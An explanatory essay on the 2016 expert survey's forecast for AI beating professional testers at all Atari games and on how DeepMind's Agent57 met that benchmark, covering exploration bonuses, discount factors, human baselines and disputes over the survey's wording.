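# Beating professional game testers at every Atari game: the 2016 expert forecast and DeepMind's Agent57

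## The 2016 forecast and the human tester behind it

Games for the Atari 2600, a home video game console released in 1977, became a standard test for artificial intelligence in the 2010s. In May and June 2016, researchers asked machine learning specialists when AI would be able to do each of 32 things, one of which was to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". According to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the respondents as a group gave this a 50% chance of happening within 8.8 years, or by early 2025. In March 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual test set. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, count that as achieving the survey's Atari milestone.

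The forecast and the result both depend on human scores. For most of the games, those scores come from one professional games tester, who played 49 games for a paper that DeepMind published in 2015.

### Learning a game from its screen and its score

Researchers play these games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), free software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built on top of an existing Atari emulator (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The original console had 128 bytes of working memory and a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and its joystick and single button allow 18 actions. The games run at 60 screen images, or frames, per second, but the emulator can produce up to 6,000, so a program can play a lot in a short time. At each step the program receives the current frame and a reward, usually the change in the game's score since the last frame.

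The games appealed to AI researchers because they were varied. More than 500 came out for the console, and their designers made them for human players, so nobody could accuse a researcher of inventing tests to suit a favourite method. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their own programs on five games, then tested them on 50 others drawn at random from 123 eligible titles. They thought general competence across Atari games was "attainable in a short time-frame", but only with new breakthroughs. Brute force would not work, because with 18 actions available at each of 60 frames per second, looking one second ahead means considering 18^60, or about 10^75, sequences.

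The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") improves by trial and error. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. To improve the policy, many agents estimate action values: the action value of "jump left" in some situation is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it jumps left now and plays well afterwards. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total is

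r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 actions away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 500 actions away keeps less than 1%. In Q-learning, the agent takes an action, then adds the reward it got to the discounted value of the best action now open to it. It moves its earlier estimate of the first action's value towards that sum. Over many repetitions, a reward comes to affect the estimates for earlier and earlier actions that led to it.

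### The deep Q-network and its human opponent

DeepMind's 2015 agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), combined Q-learning with a deep neural network that estimated the value of each action from raw pixels. DeepMind used the same network design, learning procedure and settings for all 49 games, but trained a separate network on each, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another. The agent also stored its past experience and learned from it repeatedly. Without this "experience replay", it performed much worse, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

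To judge whether the resulting scores were good, DeepMind needed human scores to compare them with. The ALE's creators had supplied a few, each an average over five episodes by a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game, but cautioned that these were not accurate benchmarks. The caution was justified, because in Asterix the beginner averaged 620 points, while a program that repeated one action for the whole game could get 650.

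DeepMind used a professional instead. *Atari early* (Grace 2020) quotes the paper's description of the conditions. The tester played on the same emulator as the agents, at the same 60 frames per second and with the sound off, so that person and program had the same information. The tester was not allowed to pause, save or reload. After about two hours of practice on each game, the tester played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the human score is the average of those episodes. These conditions allow a fair comparison between a competent player and a program, but they were not designed to measure how well a human can play. People later disputed whether the tester's scores set a high enough bar.

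Raw scores mean different things in different games, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score (HNS) is

HNS = (agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

where the random score is what a program gets by choosing actions at random. Suppose random play scores 200 points in some game and the tester scores 1,200. An agent with 700 points then has an HNS of 50%, and an agent with 10,200 has one of 1,000%. The second case is a problem for anyone who wants to average over games. If the same agent scores 1,000% in one game and 0% in another, its mean HNS is 500%, which looks superhuman and conceals the fact that it has learned nothing at all in the second game. Capped HNS cuts each game's figure off at 100% (and at 0% from below) before averaging, and in this example it comes to 50%. An agent can reach a mean capped HNS of 100% only by matching the tester in every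 single game, so for a milestone about *all* Atari games it is the more telling number.

DQN was far from that. It beat the tester in 47% of the games, according to the survey's background note. The often-quoted figure of human level or better on 29 of the 49 games uses DeepMind's threshold for "human level", which was 75% of the tester's normalised score.

### Why the question mentions Frostbite

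The survey question goes on to include "games like Frostbite", which require planning towards sub-goals and "have posed problems for deep Q-networks". In a later survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the phrase is "initially posed problems". The example comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016), which used the game to argue that DQN learns differently from people.

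In Frostbite the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a floe adds a piece to the igloo only if the floe is white, and the floe then turns blue. The player must also avoid birds and bears, and can collect fish for extra points. Once the igloo is complete, the player must return to it and go inside before time runs out. A good player therefore has to plan several steps ahead, because a floe that is safe now may carry the player away from the one needed next.

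The tester averaged 4,335 points. DQN trained on 200 million frames of the game, about 924 hours of play compared with the tester's two, and still reached less than 10% of the human level. It fell short even though the game awards a few points for every white floe, which in effect marks out the sub-goals. Lake and colleagues note that without those points, DQN would have had to move at random until it happened to complete an igloo, whereas a person can work out that the igloo is the object of the game without any points.

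Two of the paper's authors tried this. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then started playing. One scored 7,810 points in a session after about 15 minutes of practice, and the other scored 6,710 after no more than 20. The experiment was informal, both players had an interest in the result, and it compares single sessions with the tester's average. Lake and colleagues say that average came from 30 sessions, but the DQN paper gives around 20. DQN played 30 evaluation episodes, so they may have confused the two numbers. Still, these problems are too small to explain the gap between 20 minutes and 924 hours.

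When the survey went out, though, it was already doubtful that Frostbite would be among the games that took longest to beat. Lake and colleagues report two improved versions of DQN, which reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score. They objected to how much practice these versions needed. The one that ended at 83% was at 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, when random play gets about 1.5%. But the milestone doesn't limit practice, so an agent that needs a thousand hours to overtake the tester meets it as fully as one that needs ten minutes. The survey had a separate question about speed, on beating human novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of play, and respondents expected that sooner, in 6.6 years.

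Lake and colleagues also criticised DQN's lack of flexibility, which the milestone doesn't test either. A person who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to lose as quickly as possible, or to beat a friend by only a few points. DQN would need retraining for each new goal, and they expected even a change in the colour of the objects to ruin its play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Agents that scored between 278 and 301 points on the normal game scored between 4 and 11 when the experimenters moved the floes to new positions. Even on the normal game, these agents scored far below the tester's 4,335, so the result is weaker evidence of what a strong agent would do.

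### How the survey asked

Grace and colleagues wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. Most worked in universities. Each respondent saw only a few of the 32 milestones, chosen at random, so only 38 people gave a forecast for Atari.

The survey asked when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could carry it out in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This makes the forecast slightly awkward to check, because a published success proves that the task was feasible by that date, but it may have been feasible for some time before. The date to compare with the forecast is therefore March 2020 or earlier.

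Half of the time, the survey used a fixed-probabilities framing, which asked for the years by which the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half of the time, it used a fixed-years framing, which asked for the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. (Grace and colleagues print the middle figure as 25, but Grace's later note and the tables of Zhang and colleagues both give 20 for the Atari question.) In principle, both framings ask for three points on the same curve, which shows the chance of success rising over time, but people gave earlier dates when the survey fixed the probabilities. Grace and colleagues found this difference on every forecasting question, knew of no good reason to trust one framing over the other, and averaged the two.

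### One set of answers, three dates

At least three different "2016 forecasts" for Atari are in circulation, and all of them come from the same few dozen people.

| Source | Method | Answers | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Mean of the individual curves | 38 | 8.8 years (early 2025) |
| Grace | Median of the raw answers | 19 and 20 | 10 years (2026) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Median of the curves' parameters | 18 and 19 | Late 2033 |

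The raw median forecast from respondents given fixed probabilities was a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Respondents given fixed years also gave a median of 50% at ten years. For later dates, Grace reports a 90% chance within 15 years from the first group but only 60% within 20 years from the second. Agent57 arrived before the 10% date, though only 19 people had answered the fixed-probability version.

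The other two methods begin by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve's scale, in years, stretches it along the time axis, and its shape determines how it rises. With a low shape, the probability starts rising at once but approaches 100% slowly, while with a high shape it stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape and the median scale separately and drew one new curve from them.

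An invented example with three respondents shows how far apart these can land.

| | Shape | Scale | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 1 | 10 years | 6.9 years |
| Respondent B | 2 | 4 years | 6.7 years |
| Respondent C | 2 | 10 years | 16.8 years |
| Mean of the three curves | | | 9.2 years |
| Median shape with median scale | 2 | 10 years | 16.8 years |

After 9.2 years, the three respondents' probabilities are about 60%, 67% and 23%, which average 50%. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 10 years, which together give exactly C's curve, even though two of the three respondents expected the event in about seven years. Combining the medians can mislead because shape and scale are meaningful only as a pair, and the two medians can come from different people.

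The Atari answers look prone to this. A curve with shape 4 and scale 2.7 years closely fits the median answers under fixed probabilities, and one with a shape of about 0.6 and a scale of about 33 years fits the fixed-years medians well. Both curves cross 50% at roughly ten years. But pooling the two groups and taking the middle shape and the middle scale can give a curve with, say, shape 2 and scale 10 years, which crosses 50% at 16.8 years, close to the date that Zhang and colleagues give. This reconstruction uses the medians, not the individual answers, so it shows only that the method could have produced the later date by itself.

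Zhang and colleagues chose the median of parameters, citing evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts. It is also less sensitive to a few extreme respondents. The choice made little difference on the survey's main question, about machines that outdo people at every task, where the even-odds date moved from 2061, 45 years after the survey, to 2058. For Atari, it moved the date back by almost nine years to late 2033, well beyond the median answer of ten years under both framings. For this milestone, 2025 or 2026 reflects what the respondents believed more fairly than late 2033, which makes them look more mistaken than they were.

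## The games that resisted and how Agent57 passed them

In the years after DQN, scores rose quickly in most Atari games but hardly moved in a handful. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) compared their new agent with R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent descended from DQN. R2D2 had a median HNS of more than 1,900%, yet it fell short of the standard human score, or human baseline, in five of the 57 games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing and Solaris. In the first three, an agent could play for a very long time without finding much reward to learn from. In Skiing and Solaris, the reward came so late that the agent could not link it to the actions that had earned it.

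### Rewards that are hard to find, and rewards that come late

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps, and the first level has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. DQN explored by sometimes choosing a random action instead of the one it rated best. That is enough in Space Invaders, where random shots soon hit something. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent acting at random picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

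Pitfall! is even harder, because it has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose points. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that learned to stand still or walk back and forth near the start, scoring zero against a human baseline of 6,464 points. Private Eye and Venture are also hard-exploration games, in which a player may need hundreds of correct actions before the first reward.

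Skiing is difficult for another reason. The game gives its whole reward at the end of a run, based on how long the player took to ski downhill through a series of gates, with five seconds added for each missed gate. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) lists Skiing among the games where exploration is easy, since small random variations are enough to discover good moves. But the agent has to work out from a single number which turns were bad.

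The discount factor can make this impossible. A result 1,000 actions away keeps almost none of its weight with γ at 0.99, but 5% at 0.997 and 90% at 0.9999. (These agents choose a new action every fourth frame, so 1,000 actions take about 67 seconds.) But a high discount factor also makes the estimate for each action include the luck of everything that happens afterwards, so the agent needs more data to average it out. Solaris has a similar delay, because the player moves around a map looking for enemies and scores only much later.

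### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

If a game offers too few rewards, an agent can give itself an intrinsic reward, which is a bonus on top of the game's points for reaching unfamiliar situations. In a very simple game, the agent could count its visits to each situation and shrink the bonus as the count grew. But Atari screens seldom repeat exactly, so almost every count would be zero.

Bellemare and colleagues got around this with a model that assigns a probability to each screen, based on the screens seen so far. If ρ is the probability of a screen before the model learns from it and ρ′ is the probability just afterwards, the "pseudo-count" of that screen is

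N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ is 2% and one more sighting raises it to 3%, the model has trained on few such screens, and N is about 2. If ρ rises only to 2.01%, N is about 196. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is roughly 0.036 in the first case and 0.0036 in the second.

After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent with this bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for an agent without it. The agent with the bonus reached an average score of 3,439 after 100 million frames, a record but still below the tester's 4,753. In Pitfall!, a different agent with the same kind of bonus averaged −156.

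Burda and colleagues based the bonus on prediction error instead of counts. Their method, Random Network Distillation (RND), starts with a neural network whose weights are random and never change. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens the agent has visited. Its error is small on familiar screens and large on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus. Some earlier methods had used the error in predicting the *next* screen, but that error never disappears when chance affects what comes next. One agent with such a bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the agent could never predict exactly when it would cross into the other room.

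RND averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and 10,070 with 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel. It was the first method to beat the tester there without human demonstrations or access to the emulator's internal state. In Pitfall! it scored −3. In Montezuma's Revenge it rarely finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key opens one door, and the last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys for those and give up the points for opening two easier ones. RND's exploration bonus was too small to make up for those points.

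### Go-Explore and the question of outside help

Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber saw a basic flaw in these bonuses. The agent uses them up, so if it leaves a half-explored area for another one, it may later find no bonus along the way back. It also has no record of where it stopped.

Their program, Go-Explore, keeps such a record. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of grey, and stores every distinct result along with the actions that led to it. It then repeatedly picks a stored situation, returns to it by resetting the emulator to the saved state, acts randomly from there, and stores anything new. Once it has found a high-scoring route, a neural network learns by imitation to play that route reliably, even with some randomness in the game.

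This version averaged 43,763 points in Montezuma's Revenge. With features that the researchers chose for the game (the character's position, the room, the level and the keys), the average was 666,474. With similar features, the average in Pitfall! was 59,494. A later version, described in *First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021), averaged 1,731,645 in Montezuma's Revenge, again with hand-made features. Its exploration phase also found routes with superhuman scores in all 55 Atari games in a standard software collection. But a route is only a recorded series of actions, and an agent must be able to respond to what is on the screen.

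Go-Explore used no human demonstrations, but Burda and colleagues cite four projects from 2018 that did, and that equalled or beat human experts in Montezuma's Revenge. The survey question ruled out game-specific knowledge, so demonstrations and hand-made features are both a problem for its milestone. Emulator resets are less clearly excluded because they work the same way in every game, but human players don't have them.

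### Never Give Up

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, found a way to stop the bonus from running out that needed none of this help. Their agent, also called Never Give Up, multiplies two kinds of novelty:

intrinsic reward = episodic novelty × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Episodic novelty is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier screens in the same episode that are similar to the current one. The memory of earlier screens starts empty in each episode, so the agent gets a bonus again for entering a room it has crossed a thousand times before. If it stays in one place, the bonus soon becomes very small.

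The factor α uses RND to measure lifelong novelty. It is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its running average. If the error is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and the episodic bonus triples. If the error is average or lower, α is 1 and the bonus is unchanged. α never exceeds 5.

The agent also needs a useful measure of how similar two screens are. It compares compressed versions of the screens, produced by a network that learns by predicting which action the agent took between one screen and the next. Things the agent cannot influence don't help with that prediction, so training does not push the network to represent them. The researchers tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step, which made almost every screen new. Never Give Up explored the maze systematically, going as far as it could down each branch before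 turning back. An agent with only the RND bonus learned to avoid the walls but did not explore.

Never Give Up trains 32 policies in one network. Each policy maximises the game's reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, where β ranges from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 plays only for points, but it shares the network with policies that explore. In Pitfall!, the agent crossed 14 rooms before receiving its first positive reward.

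| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 4,753 | 6,464 | |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 3,439 | −156 | None |
| RND (2018) | 8,152 | −3 | None |
| Go-Explore (2019) | 43,763 | – | Emulator resets |
| Go-Explore with features (2019) | 666,474 | 59,494 | Resets and hand-made features |
| Never Give Up (2020) | 10,400 | 8,400 | None |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | 18,756 | None |

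The Agent57 paper gives higher scores for Never Give Up, 19,094 in Montezuma's Revenge and 15,334 in Pitfall!, with very large differences between runs. By either set of figures, Never Give Up had beaten the human baseline in both games before Agent57. But it did so in only 51 of the 57 games. It failed in Skiing and Solaris, as well as in Surround and Ice Hockey, where R2D2 did very well.

### What Agent57 changed

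Agent57 keeps the intrinsic reward and general training setup of Never Give Up. In this setup, 256 copies of the agent ("actors") play separate copies of the game and send their experience to a shared store, from which one network learns.

Each of the 32 policies has its own exploration weight β and discount factor γ. In Never Give Up, γ ran from 0.99 to 0.997, and Agent57 extends the range to 0.9999. The most exploratory policy has a β of 0.3 and a γ of 0.99, and the policy at the other end has a β of 0 and a γ of 0.9999. An exploratory policy does not need to look far ahead because it receives bonuses at almost every step, while a policy that plays for points may have to wait a long time for them. Eight of the policies have a β at or close to zero and differ mainly in how far ahead they look.

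Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate future points and future bonuses, and combines the two estimates:

Q = Q_ext + β·Q_int

Suppose going left would earn 2 points and no bonus, and going right would earn 1 point and a bonus of 10. Left is better when β is 0, by 2 to 1, but right is better when β is 0.3, by 4 to 2. In theory, one network trained on the mixed reward would learn the same values, because a discounted sum of mixed rewards is the sum of its two parts. But that network would have to produce very different numbers for different values of β.

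The researchers showed the effect in a small experiment. They put an agent and a coin in an empty room and ended the episode when the agent took the coin. A policy that plays for points should go straight to the coin, while an exploratory one should avoid it and keep walking. With a single network, the points policy did worse and worse as the researchers increased the weight on the bonus, but with two networks it did much better. Surround has the same structure, because trapping the opponent scores a point but also sends the player back to the start. Never Give Up played it about as well as a random policy, but splitting the network brought the score close to the maximum.

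Never Give Up chose among its 32 policies at random, however useful each one was. In Agent57 a bandit algorithm chooses. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between trying them all and playing the best one so far. At the start of each episode, the actor picks the pair with the highest value of

average game score + 1/√n

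where n is the number of times the actor has recently used that pair. Both terms cover only a sliding window of the latest 160 episodes (the paper's list of settings says 90), because the agent keeps learning and old results soon become a poor guide. Bonuses do not count towards the average. Half of the time, the actor ignores the formula and picks a pair at random. In games where scores run into the thousands, 1/√n is negligible, so these random picks must do most of the work of trying out alternatives.

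The last change was to train the network on longer stretches of recorded play. The network has a memory that carries information from step to step. R2D2 used stretches of 80 steps, while Agent57 uses 160, or about 11 seconds of play, so training can use an error at the end of a stretch to correct what the network stored up to 160 steps earlier.

### How the bandit handles Skiing

At first, no pair does well in Skiing, and the actors try many of them. A policy with γ at 0.99 gives the final time almost no weight when choosing turns near the top of the slope, so it gains almost nothing by going through the early gates. With γ at 0.9999, missing a gate near the top noticeably lowers the value of the actions that led to the miss. Once these policies start finishing faster, their average scores rise and the actors pick them more often. They then supply more of the shared experience, and the network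 gets better at carrying them out. In DeepMind's training records, the bandit settled on a high discount factor soon after the agent began to learn the game. Agent57 finished with an average of −4,203, just ahead of the human baseline of −4,337.

Results from partial versions of the agent confirm that the choice of discount factor made the difference. Never Give Up with split networks but no bandit scored −19,818, worse than random play. With the bandit but without the split, it scored −4,052. A version of R2D2 improved from −14,576 to −4,596 when the researchers fixed the discount factor, γ, at 0.9999. That score falls just short of the human baseline in their own table, although they write that it beats it. But fixing γ at that level for every game made learning unstable, so it is useful to choose it separately for each game.

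The bandit made different choices in other games. In H.E.R.O., it generally chose strong exploration and a short horizon throughout. In Gravitar and Crazy Climber, it began with exploratory policies and later switched to ones with longer horizons. In James Bond, R2D2 learned to complete the game for around 30,000 points without a bandit, but adding one led it to delay the end and keep collecting rewards, scoring around 140,000.

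### The results on 57 games

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared Agent57 with its predecessors and with MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. They also added the bandit to R2D2, without any intrinsic reward.

| Agent | Games above human baseline | Mean capped HNS | Mean HNS | Median HNS | 5th percentile of HNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 57 | 100% | 4,766% | 1,933% | 117% |
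| R2D2 with bandit | 54 | 96.9% | 5,462% | 2,358% | 93% |
| R2D2 | 52 | 94.3% | 4,622% | 1,936% | 50% |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 95.1% | 3,422% | 1,360% | 64% |
| MuZero | 51 | 89.9% | 5,662% | 2,382% | 0.03% |

MuZero had the highest ordinary mean and median scores of these agents. Its HNS was 27,469% in Beam Rider, but it did no better than random play in Venture and scored zero in both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. Agent57 scored lower than MuZero in most games where both far exceeded human level, but it had no such failures.

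R2D2 with a bandit, but no intrinsic reward for exploration, beat the human benchmark on all but three of the 57 games. The three it missed were the hard-exploration games Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. So the bandit and its longer horizons dealt with late rewards, and only these three games needed the intrinsic reward.

The researchers tested the separate changes on ten difficult games: Beam Rider, Freeway, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Pong, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Venture. Without the split networks, the mean capped HNS on these games fell by more than 20%, and the average scores in Freeway, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Surround were below the human baseline. With the split but without the bandit, the agent scored below the human baseline in Private Eye and Skiing.

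It is less clear that Agent57 needed the longer training window. The paper describes every change as necessary for a consistent 100%, but Agent57's average scores with the shorter, 80-step window also beat the human baseline in all ten games. Runs varied widely, especially in Private Eye, so some individual runs with the shorter window may have fallen short. The longer, 160-step window did make a great difference in Solaris, where it raised the average score from 17,254 to 44,200.

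Like DQN, Agent57 has to train separately for each game, as MIT Technology Review noted when it reported the result. Frostbite, the survey's example of a difficult game, had long since stopped being an obstacle. Agent57 averaged 541,281 points in it, about 125 times the tester's score, and MuZero reached 631,379.

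## Whether Agent57 met the survey's wording

The survey asked when AI could "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". Agent57 beat a fixed list of human scores in 57 games. Whether that meets the survey's wording is debatable. Of four published verdicts, two are that the milestone was met, or probably met, and two are that it was not.

### Who set the human scores

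Grace records that the survey question cited DeepMind's 2015 DQN paper in a footnote. The question's "professional game testers" are therefore presumably people like the tester who played 49 games for that paper.

The other eight games are Berzerk, Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Yars' Revenge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) added them to the benchmark when it tested an improved DQN on them. They include three of the five games on which R2D2 fell short of the human score, so the tester in the original 2015 DQN paper did not set the score to beat in Pitfall!, Skiing or Solaris. Van Hasselt and colleagues supplied human scores for a test that began partway through a game, and *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) reused them. The full-game scores that Agent57 had to beat appear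 in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015), in a column headed only "human". Grace could not tell exactly who had played these games and guessed that the players met a similar standard, which is reasonable because the scores come from the same laboratory.

Van Hasselt and colleagues reprint the tester's scores from the DQN paper for the 49 older games. In 33 of those games, the scores differ from the baseline that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used for Agent57.

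| Game | Tester in the DQN paper | Baseline for Agent57 | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 6,952 | 63,994 |
| Fishing Derby | 5.5 | −38.7 | 87.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,367 | 4,753 | 9,352 |
| Asteroids | 13,157 | 47,389 | 150,855 |
| Enduro | 310 | 861 | 2,368 |

It is not clear why the numbers changed. The change does not affect whether Agent57 met the milestone, because its average is above the higher of the two scores in all 49 games.

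The time limits could matter more. The tester's episodes lasted at most five minutes and Agent57's at most 30. A player who scores at a steady rate collects six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. Agent57's HNS was 322% in Asteroids, 275% in Enduro and 387% in Solaris, so the extra time alone could account for its lead in these games if the humans had only five minutes. They may have had longer, at least in Asteroids and Enduro, where the baseline is about three times the tester's original score. Agent57's HNS was above 600% in roughly 70% of the games, which is too high for the time limit to explain. The longer limit gives no advantage in Skiing, because the run ends at the bottom of the slope.

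### Testers and record-holders

Another complaint is that the human baseline is too low, regardless of who set it. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed comparing agents with human world records, and found that the general-purpose agents of the time were far from solving most of the games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) extended the comparison to all 57 games and included Agent57. In at least 35 games, no leading agent beat the record. Agent57 still averaged 126% on a scale where 100% is the world record, because of a few enormous scores.

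Some of the human baseline scores are poor. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Fishing Derby, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and the baselines are −8.3, −16.4 and −38.7, so the human usually lost to the console. Bellemare and colleagues noticed in 2012 that a program could avoid losing points in Tennis and Double Dunk by effectively refusing to play. That program would score zero and beat the human baseline. MuZero scored exactly zero in Tennis, which is counted among the 51 games in which it was above human level. Agent57 outscored its opponents by 23.8 points in Tennis and 23.9 in Double Dunk.

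In Skiing, by contrast, the human baseline of −4,337 is already close to the best possible score, −3,272. On a scale from random play (0%) to a perfect run (100%), the baseline is at 92% and Agent57 reached 93%.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the baseline may underestimate what people can do, and describe it as a standard of reasonable performance. The world records are a good reason not to call Agent57 superhuman at Atari, but they matter less for the milestone. The survey asked about professional testers, whose job is to find faults in games and who need not score near the record.

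### A one per cent margin in Skiing

Agent57's weakest result against the baseline was in Skiing, where it averaged −4,202.6 against the human's −4,336.9. Random play scores −17,098.1, so

HNS = (−4,202.6 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 12,895.5 / 12,761.2 ≈ 101.1%

The lead is 134 points, and the paper reports a variation of ±608 between the six training runs. If single-run scores follow a bell curve with that spread, about two runs in five would score below the human.

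The researchers' choice of final score also favoured the agent. They averaged the six runs at each point in training and reported the highest value this average reached. If an agent's true level were −4,350, just short of the human's −4,337, and each measurement were off by 100 points or so in either direction, some measurement over a long training run would almost certainly come out above the human score. Fan objects to reporting the best result for this reason, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that results from the best saved version of an agent should look better than those from the end of training. Averaging the six runs first limits the problem, because one lucky run cannot set the score by itself.

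Results from other agents in the same paper make it less likely that Agent57 beat the human in Skiing by chance. R2D2 with a bandit scored −3,851 and Agent57 with a shorter training window scored −4,279. Both did slightly better than the human, as did Never Give Up with a bandit. In Private Eye, as in Skiing, Agent57's lead was smaller than the variation between runs. It led by about 10,000 points, and the variation was about 29,500.

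So a typical Agent57 run probably does not beat the human in every game. But the survey question was about what one of the best-resourced laboratories could do, and such a laboratory can train several agents and keep the best.

### All Atari games, or 57 of them

More than 500 games came out for the Atari 2600, and Atari made other consoles too. Grace thought respondents probably meant the usual benchmark, or at most the games for the 2600. If they meant all the 2600 games, whether Agent57 met the wording depends on how far success in 57 games supports a claim about hundreds.

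The ALE's creators designed their test to support this sort of inference. They began with the 381 games that Wikipedia listed in July 2012 and kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the ALE, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. From these they drew 50 at random. If an agent could not beat the human at six of the 123 games, a random draw of 50 would miss all six only about 4% of the time. Beating the human at all 50 would therefore be good evidence that the agent could do so at nearly all of the 123, but weaker evidence about the 258 games excluded from the draw.

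Atari57 differs slightly from that sample. Grace wrote that 55 of its games come from the ALE paper, but the number can be at most 54, because the paper tested 55 games and one of them, Journey Escape, is not in Atari57. Still, there is little sign that DeepMind favoured easy games, since the ones it added later include Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris, which are hard.

A bigger problem is that researchers had been working on the same games for years. Bellemare and colleagues recommended tuning a method on a few training games and then testing it once, on games not used for tuning. Their own method, DISCO, which detected objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five training games and far worse on the rest. By 2020 nobody was treating the 57 games as unseen. The Agent57 team compared versions of its agent on ten of the hardest and extended the range of discount factors far enough to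 handle Skiing. The result might not hold on an unfamiliar game with some new kind of difficulty.

Grace considered this too. She thought other games would probably not have needed methods so different that a good laboratory would take more than a year to catch up, and the survey's definition of "feasible" allows a year. Her argument is convincing for most Atari 2600 games, but it is a guess that it holds for every one of them. The case for Agent57 is weakest on this part of the survey's wording.

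### What counts as game-specific knowledge

Agent57 used one set of hyperparameters (the settings that researchers fix before training) for all 57 games, and it received no demonstrations or hand-made features. It also passes two stricter tests, since it had all 18 actions available in every game and its training episodes did not end when it lost a life. *Deep Double Q-learning* counts telling an agent which actions are useful in a game as game-specific knowledge; Skiing, for example, needs only three. Fan says the same of ending an episode whenever the player loses a life, which teaches the agent to value its lives.

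Agent57 trained a separate network for each game, but each network learned about its game by playing, not from knowledge that somebody gave it. The same was true of DQN, which the question mentioned by name. A stronger objection is that the researchers knew which games were hard and why, and designed the agent accordingly. But the design was the same for every game, and the bandit selected how to use it based only on the scores. Grace concluded that the system used no game-specific knowledge "under likely meanings", though she noted that she did not know the technical details well.

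An agent could also memorise a sequence of actions, because an Atari game without added randomness always responds to the same actions in the same way. The only safeguards in Agent57's tests were a random pause at the start and an occasional random action. Wang and colleagues had also tried a harder test, in which the agent takes over from 100 different points in a human expert's game, and the median HNS of their best agent fell from 172% to 115%. Agent57's scores might have fallen in the same way. But the survey's wording does not rule out memorisation, and the human played on the same emulator.

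### Forty-one years of practice

Agent57 passed the human baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames each. Skiing came last, after 78 billion. These are emulator frames, four per action, since the paper says that the actors update their networks every 400 frames and its list of settings gives the same interval as 100. At 60 frames per second, 78 billion frames are about 41 years of continuous play, or about 180,000 times the tester's two hours of practice. Fan puts the full training at 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years, and points out that nobody can have set an Atari record by playing that long, because the games have not existed for that long.

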